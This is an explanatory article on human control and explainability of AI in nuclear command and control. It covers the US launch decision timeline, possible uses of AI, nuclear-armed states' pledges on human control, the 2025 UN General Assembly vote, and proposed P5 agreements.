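# Human–machine decision protocols and explainability in nuclear command and control

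## How nuclear command and control works and where algorithms enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors and networks that detect an attack, inform a country's leaders and carry their orders to nuclear forces. All nine nuclear-armed states have some version of it. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, mostly by following rules that engineers wrote. Armed forces are now adding or considering software that learns from data, which has started a debate about how people and algorithms should share the work. A collaboration protocol fixes which tasks each does, in what order, and who can overrule whom. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get an accurate and usable account of why a system produced an output. Much of the diplomacy concerns the P5, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises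 as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The United States has published the most about its system, so the account below describes that one. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, while the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) gives about 204. The counts probably differ because it is hard to decide which systems belong to NC3. Some warning radars also serve missile defence, and the satellites that would carry a nuclear order mostly carry conventional traffic. NC3 as a whole has to meet what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the always/never rule: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order.

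### One alert, step by step

Only the president can order nuclear use. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" largely to policy tradition, which the National Security Council first wrote down in 1948. The rest of the system informs the president or carries out the president's decision. The timetable below, for an attack with Russian ballistic missiles, comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

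| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that an attack is under way: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
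| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room writes and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |

These figures are approximate, and they assume that everything works.

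Detection depends on the Space-Based Infrared System, a set of satellites that pick up a rocket's heat while its engines burn, for about four to seven minutes. But Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the US coast to go undetected for their whole flight.

Teams at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, assess the warning. Partly because of past false alarms, they use two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. In Blair's timetable, though, the radars detect nothing until minute 10, when the briefing is already ending. The president is therefore briefed on the attack and the possible responses using satellite evidence, and the radar data arrive while he or she is already deliberating.

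Hays describes three stages of the conference, each with a script: a first session to assess the warning data, a missile attack conference once the signs of an attack are stronger, and an execution conference for sending orders. About a dozen senior officials may take part. Blair noted that some have failed to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The officials have no vote, and the Congressional Research Service (2024) describes their role as advising the president and then transmitting and implementing whatever the president orders.

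A military aide carries the options in a briefcase, the "football". Strategic Command prepared most of them in advance, but it can also tailor one to the crisis. The president reads out codes from a card, and the war room turns the decision into an emergency action message about half the length of a tweet. The message contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the codes that unlock the weapons and authenticate the order. It goes out over several radio and satellite links at once, including very low frequencies that reach submerged submarines. In the crews that receive it, two people must act together before anything can launch. The crews check that the order is authentic but have no means of checking whether the warning behind it was. Commanders can recall bombers, but nobody can disable a land-based missile after launch.

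### What launch on warning does to the minutes

A launch-on-warning posture allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. Writers use the names inconsistently. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, calls this posture "launch under attack", while Hays keeps that term for a launch after the first detonations. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, which the National Security Archive (2019) published, favoured firing on warning in case Soviet submarine missiles struck the silos first. The option entered the US war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

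It sets the president a deadline. By Blair's figures, warheads start to land at minute 27. The silo missiles need five minutes to fly out, the crews need two minutes before that, and naming the option, proving identity and sending the order take about three more, so the president must decide by minute 17. The briefing ends at minute 10, which leaves seven minutes to think. Lewis puts it at two to three minutes at best. They disagree about how long it takes to establish that the attack is real, since the launch procedure itself is quick. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines.

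Submarines at sea don't impose the same deadline, since in Blair's timetable they begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. The deadline exists mainly because missiles in fixed silos, leaders and command posts might not survive an attack. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks, and only minutes for some regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Blair's steps before deliberation take ten minutes, and those between the decision and the first launch take five, so fifteen minutes of warning leaves no time to deliberate.

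Outsiders cannot tell how likely the United States is to launch on warning. It deliberately leaves open whether it would fire on warning, after the first detonations, or after riding out the whole attack, and Hays notes that its plans contain elements of all three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2021), a massive launch inside thirty minutes was only one scenario even in the Cold War. Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. The half-hour case still dominates the debate about AI, understandably, because that is when a minute saved by software is most valuable and a person has the least time to question the software's output.

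### Three places for AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, identifies three functions in which it expects AI to be used most and to pose the most risk.

Strategic warning is the early detection of threats. It covers the first fifteen minutes of Blair's timetable as well as slower signs, such as an adversary moving its forces out of their bases. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several possible uses of algorithms at this stage. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, with the aim of reducing false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a failing sensor from its unusual readings. Agahi cautions that software that can detect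 a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is an attack.

Decision support is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or suggests options, for a person who decides. It is used during the conference, roughly minutes 4 to 17. A display that shows which forces are ready counts as decision support, and so would a program of the kind Hays considers, which simulates how an adversary would react to a given US move. An officer might catch a wrong entry in the display, but a wrong forecast of Moscow's reaction is far harder to catch and bears directly on the decision.

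Adaptive targeting means updating and reordering targets as new intelligence arrives. AI could sift the intelligence, revise the priority list and recommend targets. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, gave speed as the practical motive in November 2024 remarks reprinted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). Once the president had told him what he wanted done, Cotton would like to come back with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. A tailored plan could then be ready within Blair's half hour, which is too short for a plan that takes hours.

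### Rules, learned patterns and language models

People apply the word "AI" to very different software here, and much of the confusion about what is already in place comes from that.

The oldest kind of algorithm follows written rules. Hays traces it from SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose computers turned radar data into aircraft tracks, through the first missile-warning radars, which filtered clutter automatically, to 1970s satellites that picked missile plumes out of background heat. For example, the software might report a launch if a heat source exceeds a set brightness, lasts longer than a set time and moves along a plausible path. When such a rule fails, an engineer can find the condition at fault. Mishra and Reiner (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based software, which passes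 its findings to human operators for validation.

In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts a model until the model sorts the examples correctly. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers, and is good at recognising images and signals. Large language models are deep networks that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text, so they could summarise intelligence reports or draft options. Both kinds are hard to inspect because a trained network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numerical weights, which need not correspond to rules an engineer could read and check. A language model can also write a fluent reason for its answer that had no part in producing that answer.

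Mishra and Reiner describe many of the older systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Repeatability alone did not make them easy to check, because a trained network with fixed weights can be just as repeatable and still contain no readable rule. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, judged language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Greater capability may eliminate the brittleness, but it does not by itself make a model less opaque.

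### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a system cannot take an action until a person approves it. The standard example is a US nuclear launch, which requires the president's order.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The closest nuclear example is a proposal by Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, reported by TWZ. He suggested that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces, because no operator could judge among a hundred signal routes, some of them compromised. An officer who could only watch the software pick a route and halt it would be on the loop. Neuman insisted on a human in the loop, but did not explain how an operator who can't compare the routes would check the AI's choice.

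A human is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can approve or stop it in time. A machine that fired missiles on its own after sensing nuclear explosions would qualify. The Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", doesn't quite fit, though commentators often cite it as an example. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that watched for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not reach the leadership, automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official, who would then decide whether to launch.

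The labels therefore fit single actions better than whole systems. They also don't describe what the person knows. A president who approves a strike is "in the loop" even if software selected all the information on the screen.

### What is publicly known in 2026

**United States.** In October 2024 Cotton said that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled decision support tools. In March 2025 he told the Senate that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making, and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", always with a human in the loop. One system, Pathfinder, already runs close to nuclear warning. It combines data from more than 300 sensors into a single picture, according to NORAD accounts cited by Mishra and Reiner. However, Hays found no explicit US policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points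 of NC3. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although AI work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continued.

Reported plans go further, mostly at the edges of the nuclear system. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, September 2026) describes a Pentagon search for AI that can make sense of confusing missile-defence data. According to a Ukrainian summary of that story, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), the software is to merge radar, satellite, video and secret intelligence data, attach a confidence level to each alert, and show results within five seconds, preferably two. It is meant for air and missile defence, but it may not stay separate from nuclear warning,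 because some radars supply data to both. The Air Force also wants a single AI interface for maintaining its Minuteman III nuclear missiles, whose records are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*.

Two well-informed sources seem to contradict each other on AI in American NC3, mostly because they define integration differently. The Institute for Security and Technology holds that AI is already being integrated broadly throughout NC3, counting older automation and the sensors that feed the system. Two months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intends to integrate AI directly into NC3. He means use inside the system or its formal decision procedures, and he regards indirect use nearby as all but certain. His claim about intent is too strong, however, because Cotton, in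 testimony Shanahan quotes from, explicitly anticipated adopting AI in the nuclear architecture.

**China.** Official documents state principles but give few details. A white paper of November 2025 lists strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is building. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) relies mostly on secondary sources for the chain of command. According to one of these, orders in a nuclear campaign are expected to pass directly from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the launch units. Technical and media reports link AI to Chinese radars, early-warning aircraft, bombers and missile guidance, but many of these are weapons or their carriers, not command systems. The claim that AI helps Chinese commanders process warning data is inferred from what the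 technology could do. According to Wikipedia's *Launch on warning*, the Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military assessed that China was moving towards launch on warning. If so, Chinese leaders will face a deadline like the American one.

**Russia.** Perimeter is the historical precedent for automation in nuclear command, and there is little public evidence of anything beyond it. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that Russia could automate nuclear launch to make its threats more believable, but they are arguing from Russia's incentives and do not report that it has built such a system.

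Of the other nuclear-armed states, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have published little about algorithms in their own nuclear command. India has released reports on AI, but Saalman found that they concentrate on conventional and border-security uses.

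## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons or over decisions to use them. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet the American advocacy group last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements from the P5, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. These commitments are political, and no court or inspector enforces them. Some cover the information a leader acts on as well as the decision itself, while others cover only the decision.

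### Broad and narrow wordings

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. They committed themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In October the Biden administration used nearly the same wording in its Nuclear Posture Review, its main statement of nuclear policy. It promised a human "in the loop" for the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

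The formula appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a September 2024 summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China attended but did not adopt it, and Russia was not invited. GZERO's quotation of the Blueprint leaves out the words "critical to informing and executing", which define the formula's scope.

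On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had wanted a statement closer to its own pledge. That May, TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control* reported that Paul Dean, a State Department official, had said the United States would welcome statements from China and Russia like the American, British and French ones. In ChinaTalk's podcast interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the US National Security Council, describes the result as "much simpler, less expansive". He wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counts it as a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. When Scharre and Depp reviewed progress in June 2026, they still cited the November 2024 statement as the advance,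 and they called the progress "modest".

Suppose that during an alert a language model reads the satellite reports and intelligence cables and writes a one-page summary of the threat. The summary goes straight to the president, who reads it and orders a strike. The narrow wording does not forbid this, because a person made the decision. The broad wording probably does, because the summary was critical to informing the decision and no person helped prepare it.

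An officer who compared the summary with the underlying reports before passing it on would satisfy the broad wording. It is less clear whether an officer who only forwarded the summary would, because "involvement" could cover both. The wording also does not specify who decides what is "critical", so a government could argue that the summary was not critical because it was only one input among many. The president would have little time to make up for a missing check, because Blair's timetable allows about a minute for the briefing.

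The table applies the same test to the main statements.

| Statement | What people are to control | Does an unchecked AI summary breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Nuclear weapons, at the political level | Probably not |
| US, British and French NPT paper, August 2022 | Critical actions that inform or execute a decision | Yes, if the summary is "critical" |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The same, for presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if "critical" |
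| Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 | The same as in the NPT paper | Yes, if "critical" |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US Congress, section 1638, fiscal 2025 | The execution of presidential decisions | No |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Relevant weapons systems" | Probably not |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons | Probably not |
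| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing presidential decisions | Probably |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons", in which human judgement is decisive | Unclear |

### What the American officials meant to rule out

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he suggested such a statement in mid-2021. Defence officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make that decision. In his account, the American sentence got into the review almost because the officials had more pressing things to argue about.

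Britain promised in its June 2022 defence AI strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and the joint paper came out two months before the American review. These dates, from the Arms Control Association, do not support Vaddi's recollection that the review was the first official commitment of its kind among the P5 and that Britain and France followed later that year.

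McGuire does not think the sentence keeps AI out of nuclear command. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning and detection, but opposes letting it decide whether to use the weapons. The published sentence is broader, because it also covers critical actions that inform that decision. It would allow an algorithm to flag a possible launch for an officer to assess, but not to send an alert directly to the president.

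He also insists on human control only for the first nuclear use. He assumes that once a nuclear war has begun, leaders will delegate decisions and AI will make many of them, possibly including decisions on later nuclear strikes. Vaddi describes a related case that might arise in thirty years, in which a president approves one option and autonomous weapons already in the region then strike their targets without separate approval. He stresses that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today. Whether the 2022 sentence would permit this depends on whether each strike counts as a critical action in "executing" the president's decision, and so needs a person, or whether the president's single approval is enough.

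### Statements since 2024

Congress adopted its own version in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" principles including "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This puts human control into statute, but as a statement of policy, and the clause covers steps taken after the president has decided.

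The Trump administration has kept the broad form of the 2022 commitment. Its May 2026 report to the NPT conference promised to retain a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions", but dropped the phrase "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 text requires a person for each critical action, whereas one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the 2026 text. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation, which may be right. France's report to the same conference simply recalled the 2022 joint commitment.

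China's November 2025 white paper calls it essential that ultimate responsibility rests with humans. To prevent unauthorised actions, it also wants people to control "all relevant weapons systems". This wording may not cover warning or briefing systems, and a person can take ultimate responsibility for a decision without having checked any of the information behind it.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording could cover more than decisions on use, such as raising alert levels, but it does not mention the information behind those decisions. Pakistan has said it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It also endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, so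 on paper it has accepted broader wording than India or China has.

Russia told the NPT conference it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. This standard is looser than requiring human approval of each critical action.

All these statements concern how a state handles its own nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes a danger they don't cover. In a conventional war, AI planning software might propose strikes that damage an enemy's nuclear command posts because poor training data led it to underestimate the risk of escalation. The enemy might mistake the damage for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Even the broad wording would not apply, because the state using the software would not have made a nuclear decision.

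### Terms without agreed meanings

States can endorse human control together partly because they have not agreed what it means. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that each country understands the term differently. Some may equate it with a human in the loop, others with a human on the loop or some other arrangement. States also have not specified which actions must stay under human oversight. They even define "nuclear command, control and communications" differently. In China the term refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems, while the American definition also includes planning, decision-making and the direction of forces.

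The phrase "in the loop" is also hard to apply to "informing" a president. The Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns weapons that need a human operator to select targets and authorise an attack on them, which is clear enough for a missile. When a system informs a president, there is no target to authorise, and the human contribution might be anything from rewriting an assessment to glancing at it.

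In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it regards human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint and holds the human decision-maker responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. The following year it warned that, without agreed basic terms, commitments would be open to many interpretations. A party to such an agreement could satisfy its own reading of "meaningful" control, and states that read the word differently could still accuse it of a breach.

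The complaint about definitions is accurate, but it would be more persuasive if Russia were pressing for better ones. UN talks on autonomous weapons, a separate matter from nuclear command, ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop rules by 2028, but Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia prefers to discuss nuclear AI as part of broader talks on strategic stability, primarily among nuclear-armed states. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

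None of the national pledges that the association quotes mentions explainability, so it is in a weaker position than human control. A leader could keep every promise in the table while relying on a warning that nobody can explain. Russia's objection would also apply to any P5 rule that used the word "explainability", unless the rule specified what an operator must be able to find out about an output.

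### The General Assembly vote of 2025

Mexico took the subject to the UN General Assembly in the autumn of 2025, and the result was resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it, the Assembly demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they include AI. This covers more than the broad national pledge, which applies only to critical actions. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-equipped systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily inform other states how they carry out these policies.

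Resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Mexico also assured delegates that the text would create no new process and cost nothing, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state opposed the text or abstained.

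The three Western nuclear powers gave their reason in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), where they also repeated their own broad pledge. They thought the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They had a point, because the resolution mentions that AI could help with disarmament, for example in verification, but not that it might improve warning of an attack.

Other governments also thought the text lacked balance but did not vote against it. Australia voted yes. So did Switzerland, which thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained on similar grounds. The lack of balance is therefore a weak explanation for a vote against. The three governments may have voted against the text more because of its request to publish policies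 and report on them, although they did not say so.

The US vote fits a wider change of policy. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a general resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States warned of "creating a global governance regime" for a critical technology. Britain and France were not among the five states that voted against the resolution.

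Russia called the nuclear resolution premature because of the missing definitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of vote on the draft from Israel or North Korea. A vote against the resolution does not prove that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, but Israel and North Korea have made no national pledge of human control.

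Three of the states that voted no have made the broadest pledges on human control of any nuclear-armed states. Their votes suggest that they don't want the Assembly to supervise those pledges. Eight states also voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. The campaigners Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, wrote that the opposition and abstentions of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signalled "grave danger", but that interpretation is too simple given what the three states have pledged.

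### The worry about legitimacy

Some states without nuclear weapons distrust human-control pledges for a different reason. If governments single out launches by machine as unacceptable, launches ordered by humans may seem acceptable by comparison. This worry is strongest for states that reject nuclear weapons altogether, including the 74 that had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by October 2025. Equatorial Guinea expressed the underlying view when explaining its vote on another resolution. Its delegate said there are no "responsible or acceptable nuclear weapons" and objected that the resolution distinguished between legitimate and illegitimate nuclear powers.

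Mexico's resolution tries to address this concern. It uses the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times, and its preamble adds that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament. Zimbabwe (2025) explained that it had voted yes "not as a license for any use or threat of use" but to demand full human control for as long as the weapons exist. Egypt also voted yes, but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition on disarmament in search of agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

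The resolution's supporters are right that forbidding one way of launching a nuclear weapon does not approve the others, just as requiring two crew members to act together does not endorse a launch by two. Their argument is weaker for the nuclear powers' own pledges. The American, British and French text refers to "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use and has no clause about eliminating the weapons, so it assumes a right to make those decisions, which the objectors dispute.

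## The agreements proposed for AI in nuclear command

National pledges let each government decide what human control requires. Several groups outside government have proposed common rules that would specify more of those requirements. The most complete design for the whole P5 is the *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published it in February 2025 with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai.

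### The P5 framework

The design grew out of unofficial talks between January 2022 and December 2024. The Strategic Foresight Group and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held four in-person meetings and several online ones for experts from the five countries, and separately consulted the five governments' disarmament ambassadors. The talks began with global catastrophes in general and gradually narrowed to AI in nuclear command. Political leaders and military officials joined scholars and AI specialists at the last meeting, in Geneva in December 2024, but their discussions do not commit any government.

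Explainability is one of the framework's three starting principles. Operators should clearly understand how an algorithm works, and its decisions should be "explainable to human operators". The drafters separated this from transparency towards other states, which they put off to "a distant future". The five states are commercial and technological rivals, and sometimes adversaries, so they are unlikely to show each other their code. An algorithm also cannot be observed from outside, as a missile silo can by satellite. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) adds that meaningful transparency would need verification measures that "do not appear practical in the short term".

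Separating the two was sensible because a government can make sure that its own warning officers get an explanation without showing a rival anything. The drawback is that the other four governments have to rely on its assurance that it has done so.

The principle of human control goes further than any of the national pledges. It allows AI to support a decision but not to replace human judgement, and it requires people to keep control of all nuclear decisions, "including assessment of inputs from AI decision support systems". Sending a president an AI summary that nobody had checked would probably break this rule, even if the summary did not count as "critical".

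The drafters attached two requirements to human control. If a warning or advisory system is probabilistic, meaning that it estimates likelihoods, operators need another source to compare it with. Engineers would also have to "airgap" the launch command from the warning and advisory systems, leaving no electronic connection through which a false alarm or a hacker could trigger an order. The drafters concede that a very short interval between warning and decision would still leave a risk of misjudgement, and that nobody knows whether future algorithms will allow effective human control.

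The remaining principle is respect for international humanitarian law, which rules out targeting civilians, cultural centres or non-military infrastructure. This has little to do with AI in particular, since the same rule applies to target lists that planners draw up by hand.

The framework then bans several offensive uses. The parties would undertake not to use AI in NC3 to harm, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to each other's nuclear capabilities. They would not use algorithms to manipulate data about the readiness of nuclear forces, or spread poisoned datasets (training data altered to make a model fail). They would also refrain from cyberattacks on NC3 or crisis communications. The parties would "avoid" AI systems that might start a pre-emptive strike on their own based on a prediction.

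At home, each of the five states would voluntarily inspect and audit its own nuclear AI, protect it against hacking and jamming, and rehearse crises that involve it. Each would also set up ethics committees and safety institutes. Researchers would work on fail-safes, such as two algorithms trained on different data to do the same task.

The proposed joint measures range from modest to very ambitious. P5 government experts have already prepared a glossary of nuclear terms, which they would extend to AI. The five states would train together, hold regular technical meetings and bring senior military leaders together every two years. They would also agree on standards for test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and does its job. They would create an intergovernmental agency to recommend standards, suggest common test metrics and convene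 summits, and could later open it to other states. If governments resist, the agency could start by running only training.

A joint declaration by the five leaders would give political direction to all of this. It would commit them to human responsibility for nuclear decisions and for the systems that support and communicate those decisions. Officials could work up to the declaration by adding AI to the P5's dialogue on nuclear risks, which began in 2009. Alternatively, the leaders could issue a short statement first and authorise their governments to prepare the rest. The UN Security Council could then endorse the declaration.

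The drafters thought a declaration was achievable because the five states had already made such statements, alone or in small groups, but this overstated Russia's record. Eight months later, Su and colleagues still listed Russia among the states without a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons, and Russia's 2026 statement falls short of what the framework requires.

### Which clauses would bind anyone

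As written, the framework would not create any new legal obligation. The national measures are voluntary, the agency could only recommend, and a leaders' declaration is a political promise. Endorsement by the Security Council would create an obligation only if the Council worded its resolution as a binding decision, which any of the five states could veto. The bans are worded more like a treaty, with "parties undertake" to observe them, but the framework does not specify which document would contain them. Its list of what the leaders' declaration could endorse includes the principles, the national measures and the arrangements for cooperation, but not the bans. The rule against targeting civilians already binds all five states under the law of war.

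Some clauses are precise enough to apply. An engineer can check whether any cable or radio link joins the launch system to the warning system, and an auditor can check whether operators have another source to consult. The bans on cyberattacks against NC3 and on "unauthorized access" are also clear, but the second would be hard to accept because it seems to forbid using AI to spy on a rival's nuclear networks.

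States would disagree about how to apply other clauses. "Explainable to human operators" does not specify how much an operator must learn or how soon. One state could comply by showing the warning officer a sentence on a screen, while another could keep a log file that engineers read the following week. The clause on pre-emptive strikes is weak because states need only "avoid" the systems it describes. It also omits retaliation, so it would not cover a machine that fired back automatically after detecting an attack. The principle of human control would cover that machine, but only as a principle. Although the drafters postponed transparency, they want all five states to publish nuclear doctrines that explain how AI fits into nuclear command.

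The Future of Life Institute and its co-author do not pretend that agreement would be easy. They list ten obstacles:

- transparency conflicts with national security;
- none of the five has a clear idea of how it might integrate AI into nuclear command;
- it is unclear what AI adds to ordinary automation;
- the five do not trust each other;
- each fears losing a strategic edge;
- their laws, ethical standards and cultures differ;
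- information about the algorithms and NC3 systems is classified;
- there are cybersecurity risks;
- many AI applications have both civilian and military uses;
- governments may deny the risks.

On the last point, they suggest that a state planning to invest heavily in the technology might deny the dangers to keep public support.

Postponing transparency partly addresses the secrecy. The framework offers no solution for governments that don't yet know what they want from AI. They may hesitate to rule anything out, although a system is easiest to give up before anyone has built it.

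### Limiting machines or limiting conduct

Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) apply that reasoning to autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They suggest an international ban now, while no state is thought to have such a system in operation. The ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, because a state could otherwise classify an autonomous drone as conventional and arm it with a nuclear weapon later. That would make the ban far broader, since armed forces already use conventional drones in great numbers. Russia might also have to give up Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone it is reportedly developing.

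A ban of this kind limits a capability. In 2023, members of the US Congress tried a national version, introducing bills that would have barred the government from spending money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. Su and colleagues expect states to resist blanket bans in the hope of gaining an advantage from the technology. They therefore also consider limits on behaviour, under which states keep their AI-equipped forces but accept rules on how those forces operate.

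The proposed agreements are modeled on two US–Soviet agreements, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The 1972 agreement forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's passing ships, and a captain could see whether the other side obeyed. It did not limit the number of warships. A modern version might keep AI-guided underwater drones at a distance from submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Negotiators could build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined.

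The main attraction of behavioural rules is that rivals can observe conduct more easily than software. The rules do little for decision support, because rivals could not observe a program drafting a president's briefing. They could prevent some of the incidents that lead to an alert, but they would not determine how people and algorithms share the work once an alert has begun.

### The treaty that the Rome Declaration seeks

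In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers, religious leaders and other experts met in Rome and at the Vatican. They adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration. The declaration calls for an international treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

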